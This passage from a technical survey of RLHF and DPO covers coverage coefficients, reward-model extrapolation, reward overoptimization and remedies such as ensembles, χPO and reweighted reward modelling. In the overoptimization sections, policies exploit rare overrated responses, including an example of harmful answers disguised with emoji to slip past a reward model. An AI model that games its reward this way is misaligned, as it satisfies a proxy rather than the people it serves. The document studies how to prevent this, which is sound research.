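Global coverage has to hold even for a policy that always gives the reference model's least likely answer, so $C$ is one divided by that answer's probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible texts of 50 tokens. The least likely of them has a probability of at most about $10^{-235}$, so $C$ is at least about $10^{235}$.

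Local coverage always holds for some finite $C$, because the number of possible responses is finite and a policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference model cannot produce a response to which that model gives zero probability. But $C$ can still be exponentially large, as Song and colleagues point out, because the KL divergence is an average and can stay small even when a policy makes a few responses far more likely than the reference model does. With a divergence of 1, a policy can give 10 percent of its probability to a response that the reference model makes 57,000 times less likely. If the share is 1 percent, the ratio can reach $10^{44}$.

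Single-policy coverage requires much less, and most of the recent theory relies on it. Ji and colleagues describe it as necessary and sufficient for learning offline with a KL penalty. Under this condition, *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) obtains the fast rate, with a larger constant, even when noise is added to the labels to protect privacy. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) applies the condition to multi-step decisions, comparing how often the ideal policy and the data-collecting policy reach each situation and take each action there.

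These guarantees apply to learners that use pessimism. Song and colleagues conjecture that single-policy coverage is not enough for ordinary RLHF, because the KL penalty allows such large ratios. The example is consistent with this conjecture, since the ideal policy's coefficient is only 8.6 but the trained policy still gives the bad answer 72 percent of the time.

### Why DPO needs more coverage than RLHF

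Song and colleagues use these definitions to compare DPO with RLHF that trains a separate reward model. Both methods start from the same labelled pairs of reference-model responses, and both learn rewards with a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's responses. RLHF is online here only in that it draws fresh responses from the policy and scores them with the fixed reward model, without labelling any new pairs.

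If the learned scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy is at most $2R'/\beta$. The policy's shortfall is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the coefficient for local coverage within that divergence. The corresponding bound for DPO uses the coefficient for global coverage, and DPO has no guarantee without global coverage.

A counterexample with three responses proves this. The reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ a probability of one half each and never produces $y_3$, so $y_3$ never appears in the data. The ideal policy also gives $y_3$ zero probability. We can move a share $m$ of its probability to $y_3$ by multiplying the other two probabilities by $1-m$. The DPO loss depends on the policy only through the ratio of $y_1$'s probability to $y_2$'s, which this doesn't change. The new policy therefore has the same loss as the ideal one,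 even if it produces $y_3$ nine times out of ten.

Song and colleagues make the case harder for themselves. They require the rewards that DPO implies for $y_1$ and $y_2$ to be close to the true ones in absolute terms, which is more than comparisons can ensure. Shrinking both probabilities by $1-m$ lowers the implied rewards by $-\beta\log(1-m)$, so a tolerance of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ permits

$$m = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

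With β at 0.1 and a tolerance of only 0.01 points, $m$ can be 9.5 percent. The KL divergence that the objective penalizes, which the paper calls the reverse KL, then contains the term $0.095\,\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so the objective is minus infinity. The DPO loss doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the policy's probabilities for responses in the dataset. Estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the policy, and about one in ten of those would be $y_3$.

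RLHF avoids this outcome because its optimal policy only reweights the reference model's probabilities, so the probability of $y_3$ stays at zero. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail too if the reward model could give $y_3$ an infinite score, but they consider bounded scores a realistic assumption because developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's output. DPO's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, is unbounded.

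The separation is real but limited. The proof shows that a terrible policy can fit the data as well as a good one, but not that training would find it. A language model also gives every text some probability, so in practice the divergence is large rather than infinite. If the reference model gave $y_3$ a probability of $e^{-200}$, which is plausible for a short but strange text, the 9.5 percent share would add about 19 to the KL divergence. Local coverage can also lose its advantage. In the earlier three-answer example, no policy can have a KL divergence above 9.2. Scores between −3 and 3 with β at 0.25 allow a divergence of up to 24, so the local condition includes every policy and is no weaker than the global one.

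Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for the difference in their survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. An RLHF solution has to be the optimal policy for some reward function, and DPO drops this requirement in the last step of its derivation. Every RLHF solution is therefore also a DPO solution, but DPO has others. The survey gives an example from 2024 in which $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ and DPO can divide its probability between $y_1$ and the unseen $y_3$ in almost any way. That example needs an infinite reward gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$, while the construction by Song and colleagues works without one.

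The survey concludes that developers should not use DPO when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. Taken literally, this would rule out DPO for all open-ended text, since no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible answers. The survey's practical evidence is more modest. In a 2024 comparison on a public dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the PPO-trained model's response 42 percent of the time and the DPO-trained model's response 30 percent, and the rest were ties.

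*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a small applied study, gives an example of the drift. It trained language models to turn spoken-style requests into audio settings in a fixed format. Models trained with DPO at a low β tended to break the format, which the paper attributes to the loss leaving all completions outside the pairs unsupervised. Models trained with an online method kept to the format, but that method also had a reward that penalized every malformed output, so fresh sampling was not its only advantage.

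### HyPO: sampling without new labels

The counterexample suggests a cheap repair. Someone has to sample from the policy to find the misplaced probability, but measuring its distance from the reference model takes no labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), adds a penalty of this kind to DPO and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

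At each step, HyPO computes the DPO loss on a batch of labelled pairs. It then samples two unlabelled responses per prompt from the current policy and lowers the probability of the one with the higher ratio of policy probability to reference probability. The method needs no reward model. An idealized version, which keeps the KL divergence strictly below $2R'/\beta$, has the same guarantee as RLHF under local coverage. The practical version uses a weight λ that the developer chooses.

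For summarization, the team trained two Pythia models on the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and used GPT-4 as the judge. For chat, they trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from many models with preference labels from GPT-4.

| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
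| Summaries, 1.4 billion parameters: KL divergence | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Summaries, 2.8 billion parameters: KL divergence | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Chat: AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Chat: MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |

The reduction in KL divergence is clear. HyPO still drifted less than DPO when the team trained for five passes over the summarization data instead of one. The gains in quality are less certain. For the smaller summarization model, win rates varied across three training runs with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, more than half the difference between the methods. In chat, Llama scored 26.0 percent on AlpacaEval and 8.10 on MT-Bench before this training, so HyPO improved the first score but only avoided DPO's decline on the second. HyPO's chat training also included a length penalty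 that the paper does not list for DPO, so coverage may not explain all of the difference. HyPO's chat training took 18 hours, compared with 3 for DPO.

Song and colleagues note that HyPO's summaries still had a lower win rate than PPO's, and that their theory may therefore leave out part of what makes online RLHF work. They suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better.

### What a model can learn about responses it never saw

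Even HyPO's larger summarization model had a KL divergence of 49 from its reference model, so its summaries were typically $e^{49}$, or about $10^{21}$, times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. Comparisons can still be useful at such ratios because different texts share features.

Suppose people care only about whether an answer is polite, and 10 percent of the reference model's answers are polite. Training might raise that share to 90 percent while changing the wording so much that no answer from the trained policy appears in the data. A reward model that recognizes politeness would still score the new answers correctly, because the data contain many comparisons between polite and impolite answers.

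*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of coverage that captures this. The paper describes each response by a list of numerical features and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The coverage coefficient is the smallest $C$ for which the variance of every weighted combination of features under the target policy is at most $C$ times its variance under the sampler. Variance is the right quantity for comparisons because a feature that all responses share has zero variance and cancels out of every reward difference. For politeness, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 both before and after training, so $C$ is 1. If only one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers were polite and half of the trained policy's were, $C$ would be 2,500.

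This coefficient never exceeds the largest probability ratio and can be far smaller. But Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of pairs needed from the starting model grows in proportion to the coefficient.

Song and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). People compare only the first two. If the true weights on the features are 1 and 10, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10, so the third response is the best even though it isn't in the data. (The paper lists the weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) The features change by the same amount from the first response to the second as from the second to the third, so a model that learns that the first change adds 4.5 to the reward also assigns the correct value to the second change. DPO can then correctly lower the probability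 of both responses in the data and raise that of the third.

The team found the same behaviour in a simulation with 100 responses, 16 features and 10,000 labelled pairs drawn from half of the responses. Both DPO and an online method made the preferred responses in the data less likely and the best unseen response more likely. This offers a harmless explanation for why the probability of preferred responses often falls along with that of rejected ones in DPO training. In another simulation, with 500 responses that shared no features, DPO again moved probability to unseen responses, but the data gave no information about which of them were good. The falling probabilities look the same in both cases, so developers can't tell from the training data alone whether the policy is extrapolating well.

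Shared features can also mislead a reward model. If the reference model's longer answers are nearly always its more detailed ones, comparisons can't separate the value of length from that of detail. Long, empty answers are then poorly covered, even though the data contain many long answers. A reward model that credits length will score these empty answers highly.

### Explicit and implicit reward models under shift

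How well a reward model extrapolates depends partly on how it computes the reward. An explicit reward model outputs a score directly. A DPO-trained policy also implies a reward, which can be used to score any response, including those outside the training data. Researchers call a policy used this way an implicit reward model. With unlimited data and full coverage, the two kinds of model would agree.

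Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same preference data, one dataset at a time, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They then tested how often each reward model ranked the preferred response higher. On held-out data from the same source, the two were about equal, with the explicit model ahead in 52 percent of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90 percent of experiments, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3 percent lower on average and 7 percent lower in the worst setting.

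Their most relevant test for coverage kept the prompts and changed only the responses, as happens when a policy moves away from its data. They generated new responses with Llama-3-8B, both instruction-tuned and after several rounds of DPO, and had GPT-4 label them. The implicit model again did worse. Using it to label training data also led to smaller gains. Two further rounds of DPO raised a DPO-trained model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 10.1 percent to 13.9 percent when an explicit model labelled the new pairs, and to 11.1 percent when the implicit model did.

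Later tests mostly agree, but show that the kind of shift matters. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two across six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies were as follows.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same source, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
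| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models were much better when the wording changed but the meaning stayed similar, while the implicit models did as well or better when the subject changed. Unlike Lin and colleagues, the team found a large gap on held-out chat data from the same source. The team thinks this is because new answers to similar questions differ from the training data mainly in wording.

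Their explanation is that the two kinds of model compute scores differently. An explicit model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit model adds up log-probabilities of specific tokens. Making one wording more likely often makes its alternatives less likely, so training on a preferred answer can lower the score of a paraphrase. In a controlled test, they trained models to prefer four phrases of agreement to four phrases of disagreement, and both kinds learned this perfectly. On paraphrases of these phrases, explicit models were right every time, but implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time, so they nearly always reversed the preference.

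Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognize them. They trained models to recognize routes that visit every point of a network exactly once, which are much harder to find than to check. The implicit models were 99.3 percent accurate, slightly better than the explicit ones, although they could not generate a single correct route.

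Two comparisons from 2026 also favour explicit models. Zeng and colleagues trained both kinds on UltraFeedback from the same starting model. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the explicit model averaged 71 percent and the implicit one 51 percent, although their scores were close on safety and on difficult chat questions. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for how well reward models handle diverse preferences, an implicit model averaged 55 percent while several explicit ones scored between 62 and 70. Those models had different training data, so the gap is only weak evidence that explicit models are better.

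An explicit reward model is the safer choice for a policy that drifts towards new wordings of familiar content. It does not make up for missing coverage when the content is new. The explicit models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics were almost perfect on other mathematics problems, but their accuracy on chat and code was 50.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

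## How rarely sampled bad outputs come to be overrated

A reward model does more harm by scoring a response too high than by scoring it too low. The trained policy produces an overrated response more often, by a factor that grows exponentially with the error, so the policy drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates most. Scoring a response too low makes the policy produce it less often, which does little harm as long as other good responses remain.

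### What one wrong score does

In the three-answer example, the bad answer has an 82 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000 reference-model pairs. If it never appears, its score is pure extrapolation. Suppose the reward model correctly scores the two common answers 0 and 1, but scores the bad answer +5 instead of −3. The table shows the optimal policy for these scores, and the last column shows the result if all three scores were correct.

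| β | Bad answer's share | Average learned score | Average true reward | True reward with correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1.3% | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 0.75 | 5.8% | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 3.06 | −1.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | −3.00 | 0.86 |

The learned score rises from the top of the table to the bottom. The true reward rises until β is about 1 and then collapses, which is overoptimization. A stronger penalty prevents the collapse, but it also lowers the true reward that correct scores could achieve, from 0.45 at β = 0.5 to 0.23 at β = 1. With the wrong score, no value of β brings the average true reward above about 0.19.

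This can happen even when the reward model is unbiased. Suppose the bad answer comes in two equally likely wordings, and the reward model scores one eight points too high and the other eight points too low. The errors average to zero, but at β = 0.5 the policy still produces the overrated wording 40 percent of the time.

Good coverage of the ideal policy does not prevent this error. At β = 0.5, the ideal policy makes no answer more than 4.5 times as likely as the reference model does, but the mistaken policy makes the bad answer more than 5,000 times as likely. The error also requires the learner to mark down answers it has not seen. If it gave them a score of 0 instead, the bad answer would get 0.006 percent of the probability and the good one 45 percent.

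### The Perils theorem

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) examine when a reward model's small error on the training distribution guarantees a good policy. They measure the model's average error as a fraction of the true reward's range, and a policy's regret as its shortfall from the best policy divided by the gap between the best and worst policies. They call a sampler safe, for given thresholds ε and $L$, if every reward model with an average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

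In the example, the reward model is wrong by 8 points on an answer with probability 0.0001. The true rewards span 4 points, so the average error is only 0.0002 of that span. Training at β = 0.5 still raises the regret from 0.23 to 0.63.

The paper's first result is that any sampler that gives every response some probability is safe if ε is small enough, but the required ε shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest response. For a single prompt and no penalty, an ε below $L/\sqrt{2}$ times that probability is enough, and the paper shows that this bound can't be improved by more than a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. For a language model, the rarest text is so improbable that no test could confirm an error that small.

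The remaining results fix ε and $L$ in advance, as a developer would have to. Without a penalty, a sampler is unsafe whenever some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the sampler gives that policy's responses a total probability below ε. The proof raises the true reward on those responses only. The average error stays small because the responses are rare, but the bad policy becomes optimal under the altered reward. If there are at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies with no responses in common, every sampler is unsafe, because none can give them all enough probability. For an error of 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues think this is realistic for chatbots, because a harmful answer can be written in countless styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space.

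Their theorem for RLHF assumes the textbook recipe, with reference-model pairs, Bradley–Terry preferences and a KL penalty. It has two conditions:

- The reference model gives every response a probability above zero.
- For every prompt, at least one response has a true reward below $(1-L)\,r_{\max} + L\,r_{\min}$, where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards for that prompt, and the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to produce it.

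Then some reward model predicts people's choices on pairs sampled from the reference model to within ε, but the policy that maximizes its scores minus the penalty has regret of at least $L$. This holds for any choice of prompts.

The three-answer example shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. A predicted choice probability can be wrong by at most 1, and the bad answer appears in only 0.02 percent of pairs, so it adds at most 0.0002 to the average error however high its score. Unless the scores themselves are limited, the bad answer can therefore score high enough to get half of the policy's probability, which takes a score of about 9.4 at β = 1 and about 92 at β = 10.

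In these worst-case results, a sampler counts as unsafe if it allows even one bad reward model, including one that no real training run would produce. A network that has learned to penalize bomb-making instructions may well still recognize them with emoji between the words. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer the theorems as weak evidence that current methods are not mature enough for high-stakes use. Experiments are needed to measure how often real reward models fail in this way.

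### Measurements of overoptimization

Human labels are too expensive for such experiments, so researchers usually label the pairs with a large "gold" reward model instead. They train a smaller proxy model on those labels, then measure how the gold score changes as they optimize against the proxy.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced this setup. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. They optimized in two ways, by best-of-$n$ sampling and by PPO with no KL penalty. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

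$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The team chose the first formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n$ = 60,000.

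Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so gold scores fell more slowly. More labels also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using four times as many labels gave a substantial improvement, but four passes over the same labels were no better than one. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

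Adding a KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, without raising the gold score at any given divergence. The team warns that this finding may depend on their training settings. The penalty works the same way in the three-answer example, where a larger β selects a higher row of the table without changing its contents.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to patterns that hold in the training data and break down outside it. For example, longer answers may be better within the range of lengths in the data, but not beyond it. Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for noise, but it would never lower the gold score.

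Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods. For these methods, policy size does seem to matter. According to the summary in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

The most relevant recent measurement uses only reference-model pairs. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how far a policy can move with a given number of labels. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from one 4-billion-parameter model, paired the responses, and had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label up to 300,000 pairs. They then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold score each allowed.

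Their theory treats the reward of each response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain over the reference model can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the fraction of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The second term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and reveal nothing about the rest, and the best of $N$ normal draws lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the average. So the useful KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels justify about 2.3 more units. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by just 37 percent.

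The measured peaks fitted this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, so the exact formula is less certain than the rapidly diminishing returns. The team also increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the trend combines the effects of more labels and more varied prompts.

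Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt instead of training a policy. This keeps the KL divergence below about 9, half of what Stiennon and colleagues measured for their summarization policy. The policy in this experiment can't produce texts that the reference model would almost never write, which are where the theorem predicts the worst failures. Developers also have no gold score they could use to find the peak.

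### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

The oldest remedy is to train several reward models on the same pairs, each from a different random seed, and see where their scores disagree. They should agree on common responses, where the labels determine the score, and diverge on rare ones. Developers can then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance as the reward.

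Suppose five reward models score the bad answer 5, 1, 0, −2 and −4, and agree on the other two answers. At β = 0.5, using their average score of 0 instead of 5 reduces the bad answer's share from 57 percent to 0.006 percent. Using the lowest score, −4, would reduce it further. If all five models had scored it 5, neither method would help.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the reward model's beliefs about a score with gloomier ones, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst the adversary can do is to lower the score to

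$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big] \;\approx\; \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

where μ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the uncertain score $r$. The approximation is exact for a normal distribution. As β grows the formula approaches the average, and as β shrinks it approaches the lowest score. The size of the deduction makes sense, because unbiased, normally distributed errors across many rare responses raise their total probability as much as an extra $\sigma^2/2\beta$ points on each would.

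For the five scores above and β = 0.5, the exact formula gives −3.2, but the approximation gives −11.5, far below any of the five scores. Variance estimates from five models also have a typical error of 71 percent. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation as a default. They ran no experiments, and they stress that the deduction is useful only if the estimated uncertainty tracks the real error.

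The evidence on that point is mixed. Hahami and colleagues cite two studies from 2024. In one, by Coste and colleagues, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization. In the other, by Eisenstein and colleagues, using the lowest score could do worse than using the average when the ensemble was small or its members were too alike. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews the reasons. Reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained network resemble each other, and Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that disagreement among such models was only weakly related to their errors. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better, but their members still shared some failures.

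Pretraining each ensemble member separately takes an extremely large amount of compute, and any full ensemble multiplies the compute needed to score each response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes lighter versions, in which the members share one network and differ only in their final layer or in small trainable add-ons called LoRA adapters. The adapters worked better against overoptimization. But members that share a network have more in common, and similarity between members is already a weakness of ensembles.

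Other methods estimate uncertainty with a single model. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) has the reward model output a distribution instead of a number, and subtracts a measure of its uncertainty from the reward during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes responses whose internal features lie far from those of the supervised fine-tuned model's responses. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, this distance limits how wrong the score can be, unless the features don't capture what makes an answer bad.

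### Replacing the KL penalty

Another approach keeps the scores unchanged but penalises the policy more heavily for favouring rare responses. The KL divergence penalises extreme probability ratios only weakly because it averages their logarithms. At β = 0.5, the mistaken policy makes the bad answer 5,700 times as likely as the reference model does, but its KL divergence is only 4.8. The average of the ratio itself over the policy's responses is about 3,300, compared with 2.4 for the correct policy.

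Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, penalize this average, which is the chi-squared divergence up to a constant. It is the natural quantity to control, because the reward model's average error on a policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses times the square root of the average ratio. Their method, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, χPO uses

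$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},$$

and it also clips the resulting reward differences. This corresponds to using both penalties at once. If rewards span $R$ points, the optimal policy can make a response at most about $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely, instead of $e^{R/\beta}$ times. With the same three scores as before, including the mistaken +5, the difference is dramatic.

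| β | KL penalty: bad answer's share | KL penalty: true reward | Both penalties: bad answer's share | Both penalties: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | −1.53 | 0.09% | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 100% | −3.00 | 0.45% | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 100% | −3.00 | 0.88% | 0.96 |

The bad answer reaches 40 percent only when β falls to 0.001. In a similar example, Huang and colleagues prove that no value of β gives DPO a comparable result. They also prove that χPO needs only single-policy coverage, so its policy does about as well as any policy the data cover. Another form of pessimism, which adds to DPO a supervised loss on the reference model's responses, lacks this guarantee unless the set of possible policies is convex, which it is not for language models.

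In a test on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge, average win rates over three runs were as follows.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of one pass and β = 0.05, the two methods perform about equally. χPO holds up far better at poorly chosen settings, though it also declined with four passes. These experiments cover one task and one model size, and Huang and colleagues call them preliminary.

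The limit also restricts good responses. If the good answer in the example were as rare as the bad one, the two penalties together would give it a probability of only about 0.2 percent at β = 0.05, even with perfect scores, while the KL penalty alone would give it nearly 100 percent. The problem is worse for whole texts. The policy of Stiennon and colleagues typically made a summary 66 million times as likely, which the limit would allow only if β were below one ten-millionth, for rewards that span a few points. The best β also depends on how well the data cover the target policy, which developers don't know.

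### Reweighting the old pairs

The last remedy retrains the reward model to be accurate where the policy now is. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the original labels but multiply each pair's loss by

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},$$

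so that pairs resembling the policy's current output count for more. The method trains a policy, retrains the reward model with the new weights, moves the anchor of the KL penalty to the current policy, and repeats.

Reweighting can help because training a reward model of limited size favors fitting common pairs over rare ones. In a toy problem with a tiny reward network, three rounds of reweighting brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO stalled.

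On language models, three rounds raised win rates over standard training by 9 to 28 points in summarization and by about 3 points in chat, with a gold model as the judge. But the weights probably contributed little to these gains. For whole texts, they vary so much that a few pairs would dominate, so the team raised them to the power of 0.001 to even them out. A pair that the policy has made a billion times less likely then keeps about 98 percent of its weight.

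An ablation on summarization, with one run per variant, supports the same conclusion. PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons, PPO with only the moving anchor won 67.5 percent, and the full method won 71.7 percent. The moving anchor alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The ablation has no variant that retrains the reward model without weights, so the rest could come from switching to a fresh reward model before the policy has fully exploited the old one. Weakening the penalty in PPO also helped, but less than the full method did.

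Ackermann and colleagues' method requires extra training of the reward model in every round. It also requires the probability of each response under the model that wrote it, so developers can't apply it directly to pairs of unknown origin. Nor can it fix the case at the start of this section, because a response that appears in no pair has no loss to reweight. The same is true of the method of Mandal and colleagues, which gives extra weight to the pairs that the reward model currently predicts worst. They designed it for changes in the prompts, and it improved accuracy on unfamiliar test sets, but developers need new labels to correct the score of a response that nobody has compared.

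## Dividing labels between good answers and wide coverage

Developers can collect only a limited number of new labels, and any rule for choosing pairs divides them between two uses. Comparing good answers with each other shows which is best, while including poor or unusual answers in comparisons stops the reward model from overrating those answers.

### How selection changes a thousand pairs

In the three-answer example, the reference model gives the good answer about one time in ten and the bad one once in 10,000. In best-of-four sampling, developers draw four responses for each side of a pair and keep the one with the highest true reward. A side then holds the good answer if it appears in any of the four draws, so the chance of this rises from 10 to 34 percent. The table compares the resulting pairs with those from plain sampling and two other rules.

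| Pairs in 1,000 | Plain sampling | Truly best of four on each side | Best of four by a mistaken score | Truly best against truly worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary answers | 810 | 431 | 430 | 430 |
| Ordinary and good | 180 | 451 | 451 | 569 |
| Two good answers | 10 | 118 | 118 | almost 0 |
| Any pair with the bad answer | 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the true reward guides the selection, pairs of two good answers become about twelve times as common. But the bad answer now appears in a pair only if all four draws produce it, which would happen about once in five quadrillion pairs. If the reward model is wrong about the bad answer, these labels will almost certainly not reveal the error.

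In practice, a learned score determines which answers people compare. The third column assumes a reward model that rates the bad answer above the other two. The model then selects the bad answer whenever it appears among the four draws for one side of a pair, so people see it about four times as often as under plain sampling. The chance that they see it at least once in 1,000 pairs rises from 18 to 55 percent, and when they do, they will almost always prefer the other answer. Choosing by score therefore also helps find answers that the score overrates. It hides answers that the score underrates, such as a rare excellent answer with a low score.

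In the last column, both responses come from one pool of eight. A rare answer at either end of the ranking gets a label whenever it appears in the pool, but two good answers are almost never compared with each other. All three selection rules require generating eight responses for each labelled pair, so they use more computation to reduce the number of labels needed.

### What makes a comparison informative

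The value of a label depends on more than how good the two responses are. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, derive a general formula while looking for the best way to sample pairs. Leaving out a weight on prompts, the precision of the fitted reward depends on the matrix

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(1-p)\; g\,g^{\top}\big].$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the first response wins and $g$ is the difference between the two responses' reward gradients. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $g$ is the difference in features. The larger $\Sigma$ is in some direction, the more precisely the labels determine the reward there. The factor $p(1-p)$ gives more weight to pairs of similar quality, while $gg^{\top}$ gives more weight to pairs that differ in content, because labels on two near-copies provide almost no information about the reward even when people are evenly split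 between them.

The two factors conflict when the responses differ in content that people care about. Suppose the responses differ in one feature by an amount $x$, and the reward gives that feature a weight $\theta$. The reward gap is $\Delta = \theta x$, and a label's information about $\theta$ is $p(1-p)x^2$, which is proportional to $\Delta^2 p(1-p)$. This information is greatest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92 percent of the time, so the best pairs for learning this weight are neither the closest nor the most lopsided. A gap of 1 gives less than half as much information, and a gap of 6 gives about a fifth.

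### Labelling the best against the worst

The most common selection rule draws $N$ responses from the current policy and pairs the best with the worst. Feng and colleagues describe a version from earlier work on iterative DPO, in which a reward model scores eight responses and training uses the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This takes little effort with an automatic scorer, but human labelers would have to judge eight responses to obtain one pair.

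A variant that needs less human labeling uses the policy's implied reward to pick the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, then asks people only which of the two is better. The quality of the pick depends on the accuracy of the implied reward, which generalizes poorly to new wordings. A bad pick does limited harm, however, because people still decide which response wins.

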